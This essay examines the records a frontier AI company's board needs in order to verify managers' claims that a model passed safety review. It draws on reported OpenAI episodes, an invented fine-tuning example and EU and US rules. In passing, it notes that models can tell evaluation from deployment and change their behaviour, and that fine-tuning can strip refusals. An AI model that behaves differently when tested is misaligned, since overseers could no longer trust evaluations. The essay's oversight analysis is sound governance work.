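# Keeping records that let an AI company's board check safety review claims

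## A safety approval that OpenAI's board could not take on trust

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Before such a company gives outsiders a new model or feature, it normally carries out an internal safety review, in which staff look for harmful behavior and someone with authority decides whether the release may go ahead and on what conditions. The board of directors oversees the company's managers but mostly learns the result of the review from them. Safety review records are the documents and logs that directors can use to check what the managers said.

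In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that a safety committee the company shared with Microsoft, its partner and investor, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation. The committee had approved only one of the three. This account comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes it.

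Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, and no court has ruled on them. Neither the DeepLearning.AI summary nor the longer commentary by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, names the enhancements or explains why Altman thought all three had approval, if he did think so. He may have misled the directors on purpose, repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken a review in progress for a finished one. The explanation mattered less for Toner's purposes than the fact that his statement was wrong about two of the three enhancements. She learned this by asking for documentation, whereas asking Altman again would probably have got her the same answer.

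### Two boards, and what counts as a release

Two groups in this story were called boards. OpenAI's board of directors headed a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, and it could hire and fire the chief executive. The Deployment Safety Board, or DSB, was a review body, a joint committee with Microsoft whose much narrower job was to review models before people used them.

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a policy paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI established its processes in 2021. They jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to go to the DSB before its first release or downstream deployment. For each review, teams prepared what Microsoft called "detailed artefacts" recording how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate.

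So Toner was asking for documents from a process that, by Microsoft's account, already relied on them. But Microsoft's description of the DSB covers only the material that went into a review. It doesn't mention a record of the outcome, such as a dated decision that names the feature and the conditions. A director who wants to know whether the DSB approved three enhancements or one needs that decision, because test results don't show which ones it approved.

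After the DSB's review, Microsoft ran its own safety review of the finished product, during which it could add safeguards and measure whether they worked. A manager who told directors that a Microsoft chatbot had "passed safety review" might therefore have sincerely meant one review while the directors thought of the other.

"Release" here should cover public launches, new features on old models, previews for a few thousand people, and trials in one country. Microsoft released Bing Chat, its GPT-4-based search assistant, in increments so that it could deal with problems before more people had access. This is sensible, but it means that real users have the product well before the public launch. If a company counts only the public launch as a release, it can give those users an unreviewed model without breaking its own rule.

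### Why directors depend on managers

Directors oversee a company's officers and employees but do not run the company themselves. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point as an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and said one of directors' main tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Directors usually have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year. They do not sit in on safety tests, and few could interpret the raw results if they did, so they know only what others choose to tell them about a review.

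According to interview notes posted as *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, former director Helen Toner described Altman as the board's main channel for information about the company. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview, reported by Silicon UK, that the directors learned on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, another former director, has since testified under oath about the launch. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

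Toner made a more general complaint in the same podcast, which Meyer's *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (2024) quotes at length. She said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. Toner was not under oath, and she had lost her board seat in the fight with Altman, so she is hardly a neutral witness. Tasha McCauley, who voted with her to fire him, testified under oath that the directors "had real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them.

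A board with doubts like these and no second source has few options besides continuing to believe the chief executive or firing him. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023. Within days, more than 750 employees had threatened to leave, and he was back. Whether or not the directors were right to fire him, checking a decision log would have been a far less disruptive way to find out whether a feature had approval.

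### The test in India

Hagey also reports an episode from around the same time that press accounts sometimes conflate with the three enhancements. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the DSB had approved it, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. The DeepLearning.AI summary faults Altman for not telling them. thezvi writes that Altman allowed the test, which is a more serious charge because Microsoft ran it.

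Some evidence of the testing is public. Fortune (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, in which a user reported that a Microsoft chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". The chatbot was Sydney, an early form of Bing Chat, which users in India appear to have had months before the rest of the world. The forum post cannot show which model wrote the reply. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* noted that Microsoft did not at first reveal the Indian tests. Microsoft said publicly in 2023 that the tests had used "earlier models", which is hard to reconcile with Hagey's account unless the phrase includes an early version of GPT-4, as it might. A log of which model version served which users on which dates would resolve this.

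The India test was also harder for a director to catch than the false approval. Altman's statement about the three enhancements gave Toner something to check, but on Hagey's account he told the directors nothing about India. Asking for the paperwork on approved releases would not have revealed a release that had no approval. Even a director who asked "did GPT-4 go through the DSB?" could have received a truthful yes. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the DSB process had covered GPT-4, which could be true even if an earlier test was not reviewed. To find the gap, she would have needed a list of everything that was running that was not simply copied from the list of approvals.

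### The claim about the lawyers

The remaining episode, from 2023, concerns a claim that a model needed no review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until she left in 2024, gave sworn testimony about it in a video deposition that the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that, according to Murati, Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

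After speaking with Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". She testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. Peters does not name the model, but thezvi, following Hagey, identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, and adds that the head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him.

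Murati testified under penalty of perjury and has first-hand knowledge of what Altman told her and what she did next, but she can report what Kwon thought only second hand. Hagey's article may not independently support her account, because thezvi infers that she was a key source for it. Her attitude to Altman was also more mixed than the headlines suggested. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, recounts that when a lawyer asked whether by the fall of 2023 she had found Altman candid, she paused for a long time and answered "not always". Yet she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she was the first to sign the employees' letter to the board. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, concluded that the documents in evidence mostly confuse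 her own story.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He asked Schizer to assume this was true, and Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. That was an opinion on a hypothetical, from an expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, and it is not evidence that the review didn't happen. But Molo's account conflicts with Murati's. If both meant GPT-4 Turbo, people were still giving incompatible answers in a federal courtroom two and a half years later about whether the model went to the DSB before release. A dated entry in a register of DSB decisions would have settled the question, and so would a short written opinion from the legal department, if there had ever been one.

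OpenAI's directors had much weaker evidence for judging a safety process in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who also sat on the board, sent them a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. According to Field, Murati had supplied him with a significant amount of the material, including screenshots and text messages. Screenshots are evidence, and some of these may well have been damning. But a colleague with a grievance decides which ones to take, and the messages before and after are missing.

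### OpenAI's answer and the outcome of the trial

OpenAI gave its fullest public reply in May 2024, after Toner's podcast appearance. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. Silicon UK reported that he cited an independent review, which had found that the old board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. He also said that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

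The finding Taylor cited concerns the directors' motives. It does not address whether the DSB had approved three enhancements or one, and his list does not include statements to the directors themselves. His statement also contradicts Toner less directly than it first appears to. In her trial testimony, she described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, and said there was no single cause. thezvi, who thinks the directors were right to fire Altman, also insists that AI safety was not the reason. It is quite possible that the board fired Altman because it could not trust him, that no particular product worried it, and that the false report about the three enhancements was one reason for the distrust.

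Altman testified on 12 May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers used evidence from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility. Neither account of that day includes a specific response from him about the three enhancements, the Indian test or the legal department. His general denial should count for something, but it doesn't help decide between competing versions of a particular event.

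The court did not decide between them either, so there is no judicial finding on what Altman told anyone about a safety review. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn from nonprofit to for-profit, and the safety episodes were evidence of how Altman dealt with the people meant to oversee him. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that they did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported.

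By then OpenAI had a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which it created in May 2024 and gave 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards, as Fortune (2024) reported. The committee as first announced consisted of Taylor, two other directors and Altman. A committee can ask better questions than a full board with a crowded agenda, but it still needs something to check the answers against, especially when the chief executive is a member.

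### Why compare AI companies with drug companies

Drug development has had a version of this problem for decades. The company that hopes to sell a new medicine also organizes the trials that decide whether it may. It has a lot of money at stake and knows more about what happened in the trial than anyone who will judge it. The regulator's staff were not there when a nurse took a patient's blood pressure, so they have to work from records that the company and the hospitals kept, much as OpenAI's directors had to work from what Altman told them. Regulators therefore set detailed rules for those records. The sponsor, meaning the company or institution responsible for the trial, must keep a trial master file that lets an outsider judge how it ran the trial and whether the data are trustworthy. Computer systems log who changed an entry, when, and what it said before and after. Inspectors visit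 and compare one set of records with another, and over the years they have found pages that were missing, late or invented. A board that wants to know whether the DSB approved three features or one can borrow a good deal from these practices.

An AI company can't borrow everything from the drug industry. A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell its product, and people who falsify trial data can face prosecution. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the DSB voluntarily, "well ahead of regulation" in Microsoft's words, so a manager who went around it in 2022 was primarily breaking a company rule. (Lawmakers have since begun to require some records from AI developers.) Drug trials also take years, whereas an AI company may ship several changes in a month, and if a file takes six weeks to assemble, staff will skip it or fill it in afterwards. The hardest difference to deal with is the product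 itself. Pharmacies should sell the same tablet that patients took in the final trial, and chemists can test whether they do. A chatbot is a model plus content filters, hidden instructions and limits on conversation length, and Microsoft listed all of these among the measures it used to manage Bing Chat's risks. Engineers can change any of them in an afternoon. A director therefore learns little from an approval for "GPT-4" until she knows which version of the model the reviewers tested, with which safeguards, and whether users got the same combination.

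## Breaking "it passed safety review" into statements that can be checked

A manager who tells directors that a feature "passed safety review" may mean that a review took place, that the review body approved the release, or that the release is safe. Directors can easily assume all three, but none guarantees the next. A review body can examine a feature and reject it, or approve one that proves dangerous. If nobody reviewed a feature, the report that it "passed" is false even if the feature does no harm.

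Genuine records can show directors whether a review took place and whether the review body approved the release. Toner's question about the three enhancements was of this kind, so it could be answered by requesting documentation.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims from normative ones. "The model refused 94 percent of the harmful prompts in this test" is descriptive, and anyone with the prompts, the scoring rules and the same version of the model can check it by rerunning the test. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative, because it adds a judgement about how much risk is tolerable and how closely the test resembles real use. The test may be a poor guide to real use, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the paper quotes, found that models now "distinguish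 between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly".

AI companies are more careful in their own documents than the word "passed" suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* grades each of its main conclusions. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment (roughly, goals their makers did not intend). The report also lists ways these conclusions might be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

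A director can use a file to confirm that Anthropic's staff reached these conclusions and to read their reasons, but not to confirm that they were right. The most a manager can honestly report about safety is that named people judged the remaining risk acceptable, for reasons the directors can read.

### An invented example: fine-tuning for model M

Suppose a company sells access to a model called M and now wants to let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. An insurer might fine-tune its copy of M to answer in the insurer's house style. But fine-tuning can also undo safety training. If a customer trains M on examples of it complying with dangerous requests, that customer's copy may comply with such requests too.

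M itself is not new, so the sales team may sincerely believe it has already passed safety review. OpenAI gives "enabling finetuning" as an example of a change that can make earlier reports on a model "no longer reasonably applicable".

The product team asks for a review on 4 May. On 6 May the reviewers choose their test and set the limit. They will fine-tune M on data designed to remove its refusals, then send the fine-tuned copy 400 dangerous requests. It may help with no more than 8 of them (2 percent). Without safeguards, the copy helps with 124 (31 percent). When a filter first removes harmful examples from the training data, the copy helps with 6 (1.5 percent).

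On 20 May the five members of the review body, who have the final say at this company, approve the release by four votes to one. They set two conditions:

- The filter must screen every file of training data before training starts.
- No more than 50 customers, all with verified identities, may have access until the review body has studied the first 60 days of use.

The company opens fine-tuning on 2 June. A few weeks later a director asks about it.

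| What a manager might say | The same claim in a form directors can check |
|---|---|
| "Fine-tuning for model M passed safety review." | "On 20 May the review body approved fine-tuning of version M-0412 by outside customers, four votes to one, under version 3 of our release policy. With the data filter on, a fine-tuned copy helped with 6 of 400 dangerous requests. The limit, which the reviewers set on 6 May, was 8. There are two conditions: the filter screens every training file, and no more than 50 verified customers have access until the review body has studied the first 60 days. We opened access on 2 June, using M-0412 with the filter on. Today 38 customers have access." |

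The longer version could still be false, but a director could check it. If the customer list shows 64 names, the manager's last sentence is wrong and the company has broken a condition. Even then, the manager could defend the shorter version, because the feature did pass review.

### The record that would prove each part

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) lists six things a reader should be able to identify before assessing a safety claim: its subject, its scope, the harm in question and how it might happen, the threshold, the evidence, and the decision that follows. Samadi wrote the list for outsiders reading public documents. Directors can ask for more, including the names of the people who made the decision and proof that customers got what the reviewers approved.

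| Part of the claim | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|
| Which model and settings | An entry that names the model snapshot (one fixed version of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts), the filters and hidden instructions around it, and the users who will get it |
| Which rule required a review | The clause of the company's policy, with the policy's version number and date |
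| Which tests the reviewers ran | The test plan and the full results, with the snapshot used in each test |
| How the results compared with the threshold | The threshold, with a date earlier than the results, next to the results |
| Who decided | The names and roles of those who recommended and those who decided |
| When they decided | The dated decision, next to the date on which the first user got access |
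| On what conditions | The wording of each condition, the person responsible for it, and evidence that it was in force at launch |
| Whether the shipped version matches | The log of what is running, next to the snapshot and settings in the decision |

Some of these rows are hard to fill in. For example, the tested snapshot may deliberately differ from the product. To find out what a model could do if misused, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which "may require a separate model variant". A file that names only one snapshot could therefore describe the tests accurately without showing what customers received. Engineers can compare the approved snapshot with the live one, but only if the decision identifies the approved snapshot exactly.

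Anthropic's recent statements about one of its thresholds show why a claim should name its subject. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 (the public report that accompanies the model), dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that the statements can both be true, because the system card assesses one model, whereas the filing takes in the progress Anthropic expects from future ones. A director who heard only "we've crossed the threshold" or "we haven't" could easily apply it to the wrong subject.

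The rule needs a version number because companies keep rewriting their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. If the review record for Astra cites only "the Preparedness Framework", a director can't tell which text the reviewers applied.

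Thresholds need dates to show that they were set before the results were known. If M's reviewers had picked 2 percent after seeing a result of 1.5 percent, the comparison would be very weak evidence, and a director couldn't tell this from the two numbers alone. OpenAI sets what it calls "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. To verify that in a particular case, a director needs to know when the threshold was set and when the first result came in.

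The record should list the people who took part by name, since teams change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, a director reading the record two years later would find it hard to follow up an entry like "Preparedness signed off".

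Some evidence is dangerous to share, such as the details of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and a manager may reasonably hesitate to circulate it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for research papers that boards could adopt. Authors who cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers may still mention the claim, but they may not base a conclusion such as "below threshold" on it. In a company, the manager could let one trusted expert read the material for the board. If that isn't possible, the manager should make a weaker claim.

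### When the claim is that no review was needed

When a release is exempted from review, someone has compared it with the rule and decided that the rule does not apply. If that person writes nothing down, directors cannot tell a proper exemption from a review that someone forgot or avoided. They may be left with two people's memories of a conversation, as in the dispute over what OpenAI's lawyers said in 2023.

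Current policies leave considerable room for exemptions. OpenAI applies its framework to a new or updated deployment only if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not already address. If a model did not reach the "High" threshold, its fine-tuned or compressed versions "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation group METR based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, includes a full reassessment of a company's most capable models every six months. The company may skip this for a model it considers "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal compliance, has much the same exception for updating the company's reports on models.

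These exceptions are sensible, since nobody wants a three-week review of a spelling fix. But each one rests on a comparison that somebody has to make, and that somebody may want to ship. An exemption record should therefore contain:

- the snapshot, and what is changing for whom
- the clause that makes the exemption possible, and the policy version
- the earlier review that the exemption relies on, and everything that has changed since
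- the reason, in a few sentences
- the name and signature of a person with authority to grant it, with a date before the release
- the date or event that ends it

If the reason is legal advice, the lawyer should sign the advice. A manager's account of what the lawyer said is not a substitute.

Authority matters here because each company has assigned it to a specific person or group. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that drew its members from across the company, makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A product manager at either company who decides alone that a doubtful case needs no review has exceeded their authority, even if the conclusion is correct.

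For model M, the sales team would have to record its argument as a claim that nothing relevant had changed since M's original approval. Whoever wrote it would have to sign that claim a few lines below a description of the change, which is that strangers can now retrain the model. Requiring people to write out their case for an exemption would probably prevent many bad ones.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

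OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on releases but cannot approve them. It reads a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, where a threshold applies, a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation".

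A release could therefore go ahead against the SAG's advice, or without it, and still follow OpenAI's decision procedure. A manager who then told the board that the release had "completed the safety process" could defend that claim. Directors should ask for separate records of the recommendation and the decision.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. But neither its internal governance section nor its decision-making appendix includes a rule on when staff must write these records, who signs them, how long the company keeps them, or what happens to dissenting opinions.

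The newer compliance document adds a useful record to this framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach. For each model the document covers, OpenAI writes a justification of why the risks are acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A director who has this justification knows which conditions should prompt a new review. But here too, OpenAI sets no retention period and no rule on dating or signing.

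The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes". It can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major model releases", which might or might not cover fine-tuning of an existing model. To use these powers, the directors have to know that there is something to ask about, since the framework does not provide for each decision to reach them automatically. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks for EU purposes, so anyone who writes "the board has seen it" needs to name the board.

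Anthropic organizes its policy around Risk Reports, which cover all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft a report and colleagues criticize it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide on any deployment plans that depend on it. They send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors. Sending the feedback is good practice because the directors get the staff's objections as well as the conclusion.

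The board and the Trust normally get the reports after the decision. The exception is a case that rests largely on marginal risk, Anthropic's term for the argument that its own models add little to the dangers other developers' models already create. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report.

The Risk Report may not help a director who has a question about one particular release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and notes that they "will not be published with each new model release", although it promises a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model. Between reports, the director needs a record of the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval of the deployment. The officer's duties include approving such decisions, but the policy's governance section doesn't require the approval to be written down. But when an employee reports a possible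 breach of the policy, Anthropic must document the report and its findings, and the board gets quarterly updates.

Two other commitments partly make up for this. Each Risk Report must discuss how staff decided on certain internal deployments since the last report, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. That is hard to do honestly without notes from the time. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions outsiders to check whether it followed its main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". These reviewers could check whether required reviews and approvals happened, but would not judge safety. The Risk Reports "still largely rely on self-reporting", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a generally sympathetic commentary on an earlier version of the policy.

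Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because the report describes a pause in "general" release, a director should ask whether it also covers other releases, such as previews for selected customers and use by the company's own staff.

Samadi summarizes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026. The framework defines Tracked and Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It links them to assessments of the risk before and after safeguards, to safety cases (structured arguments that a risk is acceptable), and to a governance review. Samadi's summary does not include the three things a director would ask first: who conducts that review, who makes the final decision,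 and what reaches the directors of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company.

At OpenAI the CEO or a designee makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the CEO makes it together with one other executive. So the person who tells the board that a release passed will often be someone who approved it. This is normal for a company, but it makes a separate record of what the safety staff recommended much more valuable.

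### Judgements that do not fit in a field

Safety staff may object that a form with eight boxes doesn't capture what a review involves, which is experienced people weighing conflicting evidence about a system that nobody fully understands. They may also object that the form encourages reviewers to fill in the boxes instead of weighing the evidence.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes more than test scores. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model was. A yes-or-no field would not distinguish that cautious guess from a measurement. A well-organized document can also mislead, because it can rest on evidence that no reader is able to inspect. For this reason, Samadi scores how well a document supports its claims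 and reports confidence in the evidence separately.

The record should use fields only for questions with definite answers, such as the snapshot, the date, the votes and the conditions, and keep the reasoning next to them in prose. The people who decided should write down what worried them, which evidence went against their decision, and what would change their minds. Anyone who disagreed should write their own dissent, because a summary by the majority will tend to make it sound weaker.

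People who expect a lawyer or a journalist to read these records one day may write less, or move the real argument to a phone call. A company can reduce this problem by asking for reasons rather than a transcript, but it probably can't remove it.

In the case of model M, the dissenting member thought the test data were too crude. She wrote that a patient attacker would scatter a few harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones, and that nobody had tested the filter against this. She wanted the test done before any customer got access. The other four agreed that the gap was real, but thought that a limit of 50 verified customers made it tolerable for 60 days. A director who reads the dissent, and not only "approved, 4–1", knows to ask after the 60 days whether anyone has run that test.

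## What AI law already requires developers to record and keep

The company that sells model M would probably have to keep some of these records even if its directors never asked for them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and a bill with stronger auditing rules is before the US Congress. Legislators wrote these rules for regulators and the public, not for directors, and mostly with extreme dangers in mind. California's law covers risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, which is far more serious than a chatbot telling a user in India that he is "irrelevant and doomed".

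### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must evaluate the model, document its attempts to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

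The Act states these duties in a few lines. The detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the Commission's answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

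Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This is the closest thing in current law to a file on a release. It must contain:

- a description of each version of the model that people will use, and how the safeguards differ between versions
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
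- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of how staff ran and scored each test
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

The samples give a reader some idea of what a test was like, but they can't confirm its score. In the invented example, M's fine-tuned copy helped with 6 of 400 dangerous requests. Five answers chosen at random would include at least one of those six only about 7 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

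The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead but need not include the full test results, so the regulator may not receive those results until three weeks after the model goes on the market.

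Signatories must update the report when they have grounds to believe something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update and the risk assessment behind it before customers get the change. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. A company that skips part of an assessment because a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one must justify the comparison in the report, which in effect creates a written record of the exemption.

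Measure 10.1 of the code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Companies must also "keep track of" their processes and key decisions, but they need not collect this information in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request". The ten-year rule comes before the passage on decisions and, on the natural reading, does not cover them. A company could therefore keep its test results for ten years but record its decision to release the model only in chat messages that it deletes after a year.

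A company can compile a record later without inventing anything, for example by gathering the real messages and minutes from May into one folder in October. But by then there may be little left to gather. The code's drafters saw this problem with serious incidents, warning that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns what happened. So they wanted companies to track it beforehand and to keep incident records for at least five years. The same reasoning applies to release decisions, and it's odd that the drafters let companies assemble those records later.

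The AI Office has had formal powers to enforce the Act against these companies since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission must conduct certain proceedings under the Act.

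The Commission prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those aren't enough. Before the powers took effect, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the office's first months would determine whether companies treated the code as "a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture".

The office began with requests for information. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive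 vice-president for technology, confirmed requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, so a company that received no letter may have answered the Commission's questions earlier.

Directors should ask for a copy of any reply their company sent. The Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, so managers are likely to have checked the reply more carefully than they would a board slide.

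### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and imposes its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

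SB 53 requires a company that blacks out part of a published document to keep the missing text for five years. It does not separately require the company to keep the raw test results behind a summary, or a record of who approved the release. It also gives the state no standing right to demand the company's test files. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

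SB 53 is more useful to directors in prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the larger companies, about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. I wouldn't count on the prohibition to cover a chief executive who tells directors that a model passed a review it never had. Although it isn't limited to published reports, it applies to statements by the company, and it is hard to see a company as misleading itself.

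The whistleblower rules involve boards more directly. Large developers must give employees who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director, that person does not get the report. A safety researcher who knew that nobody had reviewed a release could therefore tell the board without going through the chief executive, at least if the danger was serious enough for the law to cover it.

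In February 2026 the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. They disagreed about whether a clause covered this release, and a signed and dated exemption record would show how OpenAI had read that clause before anyone complained.

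### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. They did so in March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

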